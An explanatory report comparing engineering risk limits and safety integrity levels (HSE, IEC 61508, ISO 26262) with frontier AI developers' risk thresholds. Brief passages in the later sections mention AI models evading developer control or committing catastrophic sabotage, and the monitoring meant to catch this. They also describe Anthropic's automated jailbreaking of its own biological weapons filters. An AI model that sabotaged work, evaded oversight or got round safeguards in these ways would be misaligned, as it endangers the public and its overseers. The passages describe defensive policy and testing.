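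This spares engineers from publicly defending a figure for how many deaths are tolerable. It also makes the judgement behind the table hard to challenge, because critics can't easily work out how much risk it permits. But every supplier uses the same table, whereas each frontier AI developer writes its own criteria.

### What AI developers and lawmakers have fixed

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from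 information publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

The British limit for industrial sites also uses 50 deaths, but HSE attached a frequency to it, 1 in 5,000 a year. The only words about probability in California's definition are "foreseeable and material", and lawyers could argue about whether a chance of 1 in 100,000 is material. The definition determines which risks a developer's framework must deal with. It was not written as a limit on tolerable risk, and the developer still has to decide how much of each risk to accept.

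OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same phrase, "foreseeable and material", and the same figures for deaths and damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets a much higher bar. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the Frontier Governance Framework's definition but not this one. OpenAI says it chose the high bar so that the worst risks would receive enough attention, and that its safety measures also address many lesser harms.

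Neither definition includes a tolerated probability. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI has to decide in each case what is sufficient. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was revising the framework because a model called Astra was approaching the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model had reached that level. The threshold describes what Astra can do, including finding unknown security flaws and exploiting them without a person guiding each step, but sets no limit on how likely an attack may be.

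The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to an engineering criterion. Developers who sign it must define in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by using measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments and for safeguards that work less well than expected. They must also judge the risks both individually and together, and hold back the model if they are unacceptable. But developers choose the tiers themselves. The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the term, and they found no consensus on what those methods are.

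### From one death to eight billion

The limit for industrial sites gives a rough idea of what probability might be tolerated for AI. One way to extend it to other death tolls is to keep the product of deaths and yearly frequency constant. For the British limit this product is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so the tolerated frequency for an accident with *N* deaths is 0.01/*N*. The Netherlands has used a steeper rule for industrial sites, under which ten times as many deaths reduce the tolerated frequency a hundredfold. Applied to the British limit, this rule gives 0.5/*N*².

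| Deaths in one event | Tolerated yearly frequency, 0.01/*N* | Tolerated yearly frequency, 0.5/*N*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | About 1 in 130 quintillion |

The first row applies to a whole site and everyone around it, and the separate limits on individual risk would usually be stricter. The lower rows apply the method far beyond its intended use. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam or a crowd crush in a sports stadium.

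The limit for 1,000 deaths is demanding, but engineers in other industries work with probabilities of that size. The limit in the last row, for human extinction, has little practical meaning. No test or accident record could confirm a risk of 1 in 800 billion a year, and the chance of a mistake in any analysis that produced such a figure would be far higher than the figure itself. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in a 2010 paper on risks such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a safety argument is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the risk is at least 1 in 10 million. That is 80,000 times the limit in the table, however small the risk would be if the argument were sound.

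The limits on individual risk lead to a very different answer. If an AI system had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would also be 1 in a million, at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. The upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would allow about a 1% chance of extinction per century, which almost nobody would call tolerable.

ALARP works somewhat better, because the value of a precaution rises with the number of lives at stake. At £1 million per death prevented, removing a 1 in a million chance of 8 billion deaths would be worth £8 billion, before applying any multiple for gross disproportion. But this calculation counts only people alive today, and HSE acknowledges that there are no agreed weights for irreversible effects on future generations. Industrial regulators can tighten a limit after an accident, but nobody could do so after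 an accident that killed everyone.

Another option is to rule out such an outcome. HSE accepts that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood", and Jackson and colleagues find a similar idea in the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines. A ban works well for weapons, which governments can define and prohibit, but it's harder to apply to a general-purpose model with a small and disputed chance of contributing to a catastrophe, because banning *any* such chance could rule out every advanced model.

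### Whether AI developers should have a numerical limit

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung make the main case for numerical risk limits in their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold might specify that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold because it directly addresses what people care about, but much harder to evaluate reliably. So they recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model.

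Radiation protection works roughly this way. Regulators decided on a tolerable chance of death, and employers measure the dose. The analogy is weaker when it comes to linking the measurement to the risk, because scientists have decades of evidence linking dose to cancer and far less linking a model's test scores to deaths. But if a developer has to state that link explicitly, others can at least criticise it.

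Campos and colleagues, who developed their framework at the nonprofit SaferAI, also want developers to state their risk tolerance first, preferably as a probability and a severity. The developer then converts the tolerance into measurable indicators, some for the danger from the model and some for the strength of its safeguards. If the danger indicators pass a set level, the safeguard indicators must reach a matching level that keeps the overall risk within the tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues explain that when a developer has not tied a safeguard to a particular scenario of harm, it is hard to justify the safeguard or decide how strong it should be. Capability thresholds also take little account of how many people want to misuse the model, so the risk can rise while the capability stays the same.

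The first argument against numerical risk limits is that too little is known about the risks. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm, and Jackson and colleagues add that experts disagree about which scenarios could lead to catastrophe and how likely each one is. Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, also describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how to reduce them.

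A precise figure can mislead when the inputs behind it are uncertain. An estimate of the risk of an attack that kills 1,000 people might multiply four uncertain quantities, such as the number of likely attackers and the share who get past the safeguards. If each could be ten times too high or too low, an estimate of 1 in a million a year could mean a true risk anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, a developer that wanted to release the model could choose assumptions that kept the estimate below it. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, are also hard to express as a probability and a number of victims.

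These are strong objections to trusting a single estimate, but weaker objections to having a limit. A developer can compare a whole range of estimates with the limit. If even the optimistic end is too high, the risk is clearly unacceptable. If the limit falls within the range, the developer needs a rule for handling uncertainty. HSE's rule is that the less certain the assessment, the more stringent the precautions should be, especially where harm would be irreversible. HSE also warns against treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. A company that releases a model has accepted some probability of harm, even if it hasn't tried to estimate it.

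### Who should set the limit

A company that sets its own limit can loosen it when a competitor moves ahead. Separate limits for each company also don't cap the total risk to society. If ten developers each allow a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people, and the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one such incident is about 1 in 10,000. The railway rule deals with this by giving each system a twentieth of the total, but no AI developer has the authority to assign shares to its competitors. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds.

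The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, the first of which is the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Britain has a respected AI Security Institute, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must decide which risks to accept.

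Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced four principles for AI to another group of MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The principles are human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. They address how to supervise developers but don't set a tolerable level of risk. Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation.

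If governments take on the decision, they must also choose where to write it down. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends leaving thresholds to well-resourced authorities instead of fixing them in primary legislation, because AI changes quickly. It also opposes making the AI Security Institute a regulator, which could damage the institute's reputation for independence. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies publish a common scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It models the scale on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The common scale would replace those that companies write for themselves, but a hazard level does not specify what probability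 of harm is tolerable.

Delegating the details makes sense, since legislators are unlikely to keep a list of AI capabilities up to date. But the tolerable level of harm depends more on values than on technical knowledge, and it needn't change with every new model. Canvey Island is a precedent for leaving that decision to politicians. The ministers in that case could use published estimates of the risk, though, whereas politicians deciding about frontier AI would first have to get developers or independent experts to produce some.

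## Deciding how much protection a hazard needs: safety integrity levels

After setting a limit, a company must work out how much each protective device has to contribute to meeting it. IEC 61508 grades this contribution as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and ISO 26262 has a similar scale for cars, from A to D. Each grade applies to a safety function, which is a specific task such as closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. The grade determines how often the hardware may fail at the task and how carefully engineers must specify, program and check the system that performs it. AI developers' capability tiers serve a similar purpose but don't specify failure rates.

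### Random and systematic failures

The grade covers both hardware and working methods because equipment fails in two ways. Random failures come from wear, heat and small manufacturing defects. Nobody can predict when a particular pressure sensor will fail, but a firm with records of thousands of sensors can estimate how many will fail in a year. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design or software. If a programmer enters the shut-off pressure in the wrong unit, every copy of the controller will leave the valve open when the pressure rises. A second controller helps if the first one burns out, but not if both contain the same mistake.

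Engineers used to estimate the safety of a system from the failure rates of its parts, often with a fault tree. Redmill (2000) explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that this was never very exact, and that it stopped working when software took over safety functions, because software doesn't wear out and all its faults are systematic. In response, the safety integrity level (SIL) kept a numerical target and added development methods to deal with mistakes that component failure rates leave out.

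### The four levels

IEC 61508 has two versions of the scale. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often, or all the time, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Occasional use: probability of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
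|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

*Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) uses a car to explain the difference. An airbag may go unused for years, and a faulty one does no harm until there is a crash. The rate of injury therefore depends on how often the car crashes as well as how often the airbag fails. Steering is in use all the time, so a dangerous failure can cause an accident straight away.

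For functions in occasional use, the probability of failure also depends on how often someone tests them. If a shut-off valve sticks open, nobody finds out until the next test or emergency. On average the fault stays hidden for half the time between tests, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. If a valve sticks once in 50 years on average and is tested yearly, the probability is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing the same valve every six months lowers the probability to 0.005, which is within SIL 2.

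The two versions of the scale can also give the same equipment different grades. Foord and colleagues imagine a function that fails once in 50 years and protects against two hazards. The first occurs 25 times a year, so the function counts as frequently used and qualifies for SIL 1. The second occurs once in ten years. The first hazard in effect tests the function about every two weeks, or 0.04 years. The probability that the function fails against the second hazard is therefore 0.04/(2 × 50), or 4 in 10,000, which qualifies for SIL 3. Foord and colleagues report that the double meaning of "SIL" has caused considerable confusion.

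### Working out the level for a reactor

IEC 61508 and the related standard for the process industry describe several ways to choose a SIL. One of the most transparent is layer-of-protection analysis, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers developed. Analysts start with an event that could lead to an accident, estimate how often it happens, and lower that estimate for each independent layer of protection that could prevent the accident. If the remaining frequency is above the limit, a new safety function has to reduce it to the limit.

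Suppose cooling failures cause the pressure in a chemical reactor to rise dangerously 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. An alarm prompts the operator to open a vent, but this fails 1 time in 10. With no other protection, the reactor would burst 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. The company's limit for bursts is 1 in 10,000 a year, so it adds a function that automatically shuts off the flow of chemicals. This function may fail with a probability of at most 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005, or 5 times in 1,000 demands, which corresponds to SIL 2.

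The engineers who build the shut-off function need to know its maximum allowed failure probability as well as its SIL. A function that fails 9 times in 1,000 demands is also SIL 2, but the reactor would then burst 0.02 × 0.009 = 0.00018 times a year, almost twice the limit. Even if tested every six months, the valve in the earlier example would use up the whole allowed failure probability, leaving none for the sensor and the controller.

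The result also depends heavily on the alarm. Foord and colleagues credit it with reducing the risk by a factor of at most 10, and only if it is independent of the ordinary control system, the operator has enough time to respond, and there is something effective to do. If the alarm runs on the same controller as the cooling, one fault could both raise the pressure and silence the alarm. Without this credit, the shut-off function would be allowed to fail at most 5 times in 10,000 demands, and the company would need SIL 3. This matters in practice. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, reports that many petrochemical processes rely on operators to reduce risk.

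Two layers can also fail together if they share a part. Suppose the alarm and the shut-off function use the same pressure sensor, which fails 2.5 times in 1,000 demands. Each layer could still meet its own target, but whenever the sensor failed, the reactor would have no protection. It would therefore burst at least 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0005 times a year, five times the limit.

Analysts must also add up the causes of an accident, because the limit applies to all of them together. If a blocked outlet raised the pressure another 0.2 times a year, and the same alarm covered it, the shut-off function could be allowed to fail at most 2.5 times in 1,000 demands. Analysts who compared each cause separately with the full limit would miss this stricter requirement. Chambers, writing for process engineers, describes the choice between analysing one cause or several as a common issue.

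Real figures are less precise than these. Foord and colleagues describe a gas compressor where high pressure could release gas and cause an explosion that could kill two workers. The analysts allowed for the protection provided by the control system, the precautions against ignition, and the fact that people spent at most 20 minutes a day in the building. Their target for the explosion was 1 in 10 million a year. They guessed that one possible cause, the closure of a valve downstream, might happen anywhere from once a year to once in ten years. The lower estimate led to SIL 2 and the higher one to SIL 3, which costs more to achieve.

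Most functions need no SIL. Foord and colleagues describe a fairly typical offshore gas platform with 300 functions, of which 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. They regard a requirement for SIL 3 or SIL 4 as a sign that the plant relies too much on its electronic safety systems and may need a redesign. Higher levels usually require duplicate equipment and more frequent tests. For example, one pipeline that needed SIL 2 had to have a backup isolation valve because a single valve was not reliable enough.

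A team with hundreds of functions to assess may begin with a quicker method called a risk graph. The team chooses a broad category for the consequences, the time people spend in danger, the chance of escape and the frequency of the event, then reads the SIL off the graph. Foord and colleagues found that a team could assess about 25 functions a day with a risk graph, compared with about five using layer-of-protection analysis. They recommend using the risk graph first, then reassessing more carefully any function rated SIL 2 or above. The risk graph is crude because each category spans a factor of about ten and the errors multiply.

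Machine makers have a points system for assigning SILs. In an example from Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a manufacturer's guide to the machinery standard, a hazard scores 4 for how often people are exposed, 5 for the probability of the dangerous event and 5 for how hard it is to avoid. The total of 14, combined with a severity of 3 out of 4, gives SIL 3.

### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

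Under ISO 26262, analysts determine a level by assuming that the fault has occurred and rating what could happen next, so the level does not depend on how often the fault will occur. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transport department, considers this a strength because it separates the danger of a hazard from the failure rate of the components.

Severity (S) is how badly someone could be hurt, exposure (E) is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability (C) is how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. The percentages below are the usual guide to the classes.

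| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injury | Very rare situation | At least 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injury, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | More than 10% of driving time | – |

Analysts look up the three classes in a table to find the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. In the table, class numbers that add up to 10 give ASIL D, the strictest level. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

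Suppose a fault locks the steering at motorway speed. The crash could kill people (S3), motorway driving takes up more than a tenth of driving time (E4), and the driver can do little with a locked wheel (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, so the supplier must work to ASIL D.

Suppose the power steering cuts out on a tight bend in town. The wheel still turns but is suddenly heavy, and the car may run wide. The analysts expect severe injuries that people would probably survive (S2). Such bends account for a few per cent of driving time (E3), and more than 90% of drivers would still get the car round the bend (C2). The three ratings add up to 7, which gives ASIL A.

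Successive classes of exposure and controllability differ by about a factor of ten, so each step from A to D represents roughly ten times as much risk. In the table, one step in severity, from a severe injury to a probable death, counts the same as a tenfold change in exposure.

The ratings are still a matter of judgement. An analyst who treats "motorways", "motorways in the rain" and "bends on motorways in the rain" as separate situations can make each look rare and so lower the ASIL. The British motor industry's 1994 guidelines graded vehicle software only by how much control people in the car would still have after a failure. According to Redmill, the guidelines left out the eventual consequences of a failure because these were thought too speculative to use. ISO 26262 covers more factors, so analysts have more to disagree about.

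A supplier can also legitimately lower the level by changing the product or limiting where it is used. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the examples of letting a person intervene, which improves controllability, and keeping autonomous vehicles to sunny, dry regions, which reduces exposure to snow. In the second case, the lower level is valid only while the vehicles stay in those regions.

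For each hazardous event, the supplier writes a safety goal, such as preventing the steering from locking. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that the requirements derived from a goal inherit its ASIL. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them. A shared sensor or processor can therefore require ASIL D because of one dangerous function, even if nothing else it does is critical.

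### Hardware targets

The ASIL also determines how reliable the hardware must be. ISO 26262 has three main measures:

| ASIL | Dangerous random failures per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target | No target |
| B (recommended) | Below 1 in 10 million | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | Below 1 in 10 million | At least 97% | At least 80% |
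| D | Below 1 in 100 million | At least 99% | At least 90% |

The first measure is the rate at which random hardware failures violate the safety goal. The second is the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that pose no immediate danger or are covered by a safety mechanism. For the steering, that mechanism could be a circuit that detects a faulty torque sensor and cuts power to the motor. The third concerns faults that stay hidden, such as a failure of that circuit, which nobody would notice until the sensor also failed.

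A million cars that each drive for 300 hours a year drive 300 million hours in total. Across that fleet, the ASIL D limit would permit up to three dangerous steering failures a year. The limit covers only random hardware failures, so a software mistake that locked the steering in a hundred cars would not count towards the three.

### Splitting one requirement between two parts

Developing a complicated component to ASIL D is expensive and sometimes impossible, for example when the supplier wants to use a computer designed for another purpose. ISO 26262 allows an alternative called ASIL decomposition, in which the supplier gives the same safety requirement to two parts, each able to satisfy it alone, and develops each part to a lower level. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the main combinations: ASIL D can be split into C and A or into two Bs, C into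 B and A, and B into two As.

The main steering controller could have one ASIL B requirement, which is never to command the steering to lock. A separate monitor could have the other, which is to cut the motor's power if the controller does command a lock. Engineers write each requirement as "ASIL B(D)", with the original level in brackets, because some of the later work, such as integrating the parts, still has to meet ASIL D. The targets for random hardware failures also stay the same. Decomposition relaxes only the precautions against systematic mistakes, on the assumption that the same mistake is unlikely to appear in two teams' work or in two designs.

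The two parts therefore have to be sufficiently independent, which is hard to show. A shared power supply or clock could disable both, as could a shared sensor like the one in the reactor. Two programs that share no hardware can still fail together, because the teams that wrote them may both misread the same sentence of the specification or overlook the same rare case.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 programs, written separately to one specification, on a million test cases each. The programs were individually quite reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) similarly conclude from their experience with critical systems that using diverse components almost certainly improves reliability, but that it is very difficult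 to say by how much, or to show that it helps in a particular case.

Decomposition also works best when switching something off makes the car safe. If the monitor cuts power to the steering motor, a driver can still turn the wheel by hand. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* argues that it has to keep operating after a fault. A monitor that can only switch the steering off is therefore not enough.

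Rules for combining levels differ between standards, which has led to mistakes. Redmill heard an engineer cite IEC 61508 and claim that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". At the time, only a British defence standard allowed anything similar, under strict conditions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lets two elements count as one level higher for systematic failures, but only if they are sufficiently independent. The corresponding part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is under revision and was at the working-draft stage in March 2026.

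### What a level means for software

Usually nobody has measured how often a SIL 3 program fails, because confirming the low failure rate that SIL 3 requires would take an impractical amount of testing. Instead, the level determines which methods the developer should use. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) defines the ASIL in this sense, as the degree of rigour required in activities such as testing and documentation.

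According to Redmill, SIL 1 calls for sound basic practice, including a quality system, documented decisions, thorough checking and independent assessment. Higher levels keep these and add stricter methods. ISO 26262 lists its methods in tables and rates each one as recommended, highly recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the table for handling errors. At ASIL C, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, in which the software drops less important functions to protect essential ones. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which separate software does the same job.

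Testing becomes stricter in a similar way. Suppose a program closes a valve if the pressure is high and the valve is open, or if an operator presses a button. At the lower levels, tests may only need to run every line of code, or make each decision come out both true and false. For ASIL D, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. These tests could reveal that the program fails to respond to the button when the pressure is low, but not that the specification gave the wrong pressure threshold.

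Medical device makers follow IEC 62304, which has three software safety classes and no target failure rates. Software is class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if measures outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Otherwise it is class B if the possible injury is not serious, and class C if the injury could be serious or fatal. Analysts assume the software will fail and consider what would happen next.

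A fault in the program that controls a morphine pump could kill a patient, so the program would normally be in class C. The maker might justify a lower class by adding a separate mechanical limit on the flow. All three classes require written requirements and tests of the complete software. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on individual units, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

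### Whether the methods deliver the rate

Critics of SILs have complained for decades that the term covers both a failure rate and a way of working, and that the link between the two is weak. In his lecture notes, Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, describes what he calls a circular argument. Engineers can't measure how often software fails, so they follow a recommended process instead, but they can't easily measure whether the process succeeded either.

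Redmill makes the same point in more detail. The methods in the standards' tables reflect judgements about what ought to be enough to support a claim. A company can follow all of them and still miss the target, and even if it meets the target, it cannot prove that it has. Redmill quotes two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, who warn against reasoning that a system must be SIL 3 because the company followed the SIL 3 process. At most, the process produces evidence for that conclusion, and someone still has to assess it. He also cites Lindsay and McDermid, who complain that the standards give little guidance on how to assess that evidence.

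Some suppliers make the opposite mistake, calculating a failure rate from hardware data and calling their product SIL 2 without having used the corresponding development process. Others sell a "SIL 3 pump" as if the level described the component, although safety depends on what the component does in a particular system. iESM's *Application Note 9*, part of a handbook on engineering safety management, also warns that people tend to misuse the idea of safety integrity. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved. This should make the labels easier to interpret, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence that the methods work.

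Even an accurate SIL covers only reliability, and sometimes another property matters more. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed after a momentary loss of power during a routine test and took about an hour to restart. Meanwhile, the controllers had only an old radio system. A system that failed more often but recovered in seconds might have been safer. A safety function can also create a hazard, as when a fire system releases a smothering gas into a room full of people.

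Choosing a SIL this way also conflicts with ALARP. A company chooses the SIL early, by comparing the risk with a fixed limit. But ALARP requires it to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it can't know that cost until it has a design. The reactor's shut-off function meets the limit at 5 failures in 1,000, but the company might still have to fit a second valve if one turned out to be cheap. An engineer who treated SIL 2 as the final answer would never consider the second valve.

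Redmill still thinks SILs are useful, provided engineers treat them as targets and examine the evidence. A demanding process makes some mistakes less likely and leaves records that an assessor can check. Engineers can also use the level to direct effort to the functions that matter most, which is sensible even if nobody knows exactly how much each method achieves. Redmill points out that engineers could do all this without SILs by working directly from the required failure rate, so the level is mainly a convenient shorthand.

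The best evidence for the defenders comes from aviation, which also requires stricter software development where failure would be more serious. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The methods are mostly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, which are fairly ordinary but slow and expensive. The record is impressive given the very large number of flights, but it doesn't show which of the methods are necessary, or that a car supplier or machine builder would get the same results with less experience and weaker outside scrutiny.

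The accidents that did happen came mainly from the earlier steps, when engineers identified the hazards and decided what the system had to do. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond quickly. Under that classification the function did not need a second sensor, and careful programming could not make up for that decision.

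## Deciding how much protection a capability needs: the AI developers' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also require more protection against greater dangers, but their tiers rank the danger rather than the protection. Each tier describes what a model could do without safeguards, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a tier, the developer strengthens its safeguards against misuse, theft or the model's own actions. None of the three states an acceptable failure rate for those safeguards.

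### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains a table with three columns. The first lists the thresholds, the second sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the third sets out what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In shortened form:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
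|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters, exemptions for trusted users and rewards for reporting weaknesses | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Ability to replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much better security |
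| Enough access and independence for an AI system to commit sabotage with catastrophic effects | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research in fields such as AI itself | Log critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, and test models and safeguards more thoroughly | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

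Anthropic commits only to the middle column, partly because it doubts the world would be safer if it stopped while less careful competitors continued. It still expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for new weapons.

The two columns differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that its models would not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, even a malicious insider with full access. The developer's controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic also recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND (unrelated to SIL 4). Security at this level should withstand most hacking operations by leading states. Anthropic's own plan includes recording all critical development work and using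 AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, but a company could do all of this without knowing whether its security was good enough.

Anthropic keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. One goal was to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal in October 2026. It built an automated system to attack its own biological weapons filters, and compared the results with what outsiders had found in its reward programmes between April and September. This comparison is useful and fairly easy to check, but it only measures how good the company is at finding jailbreaks, and many could still remain.

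### When AI research counts as automated

The threshold for automated research is the most precisely defined of the four, and Anthropic has had the most trouble with it. A developer would meet it by having models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that the pace doubles, would also meet it.

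Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples the computing power it uses and its algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale of its models then grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Two such years would give 81-fold growth (9 × 9), so the developer has to achieve 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold, to double its rate of progress.

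The doubling must be relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

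Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that it meant doubling progress, not researchers' productivity, because researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make twice as much progress. In July it decided that AI would not meet the threshold by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its usual rate, perhaps because new ideas were getting harder to find. Although AI would then have doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, the existing trend might simply continue, and Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

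### Why Anthropic gave up most of its fixed levels

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was closer to an engineering standard. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required controls, and specified in advance how the company would test for the next level.

Even Anthropic, which wrote these rules, found them hard to follow. Its record of changes to the policy lists what it got wrong in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It completed one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the specified autonomy tests with others it considered better. In one field, it did not design the tests to show the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale, because nobody could confidently predict what a model of that size could do. None of these lapses seems dangerous, but they suggest that the company had specified its tests more precisely than the science allowed.

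The second version, in October 2024, replaced the specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgements that were more subjective than it would like.

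Version 3 followed two weeks later. It kept the ASL-3 label for existing protections but stopped listing the controls that future models would need. Anthropic explained that it could not yet say in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough, and that a fixed list had proved too rigid. A developer should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low and explain which attackers the argument covers.

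This is a reasonable response to the problem. Redmill complained that engineers using SILs treat following the prescribed process as proof of the result, and an AI developer with a fixed list could make the same mistake. But a "strong" argument is much harder to check than a list. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks independent bodies should ultimately judge the arguments.

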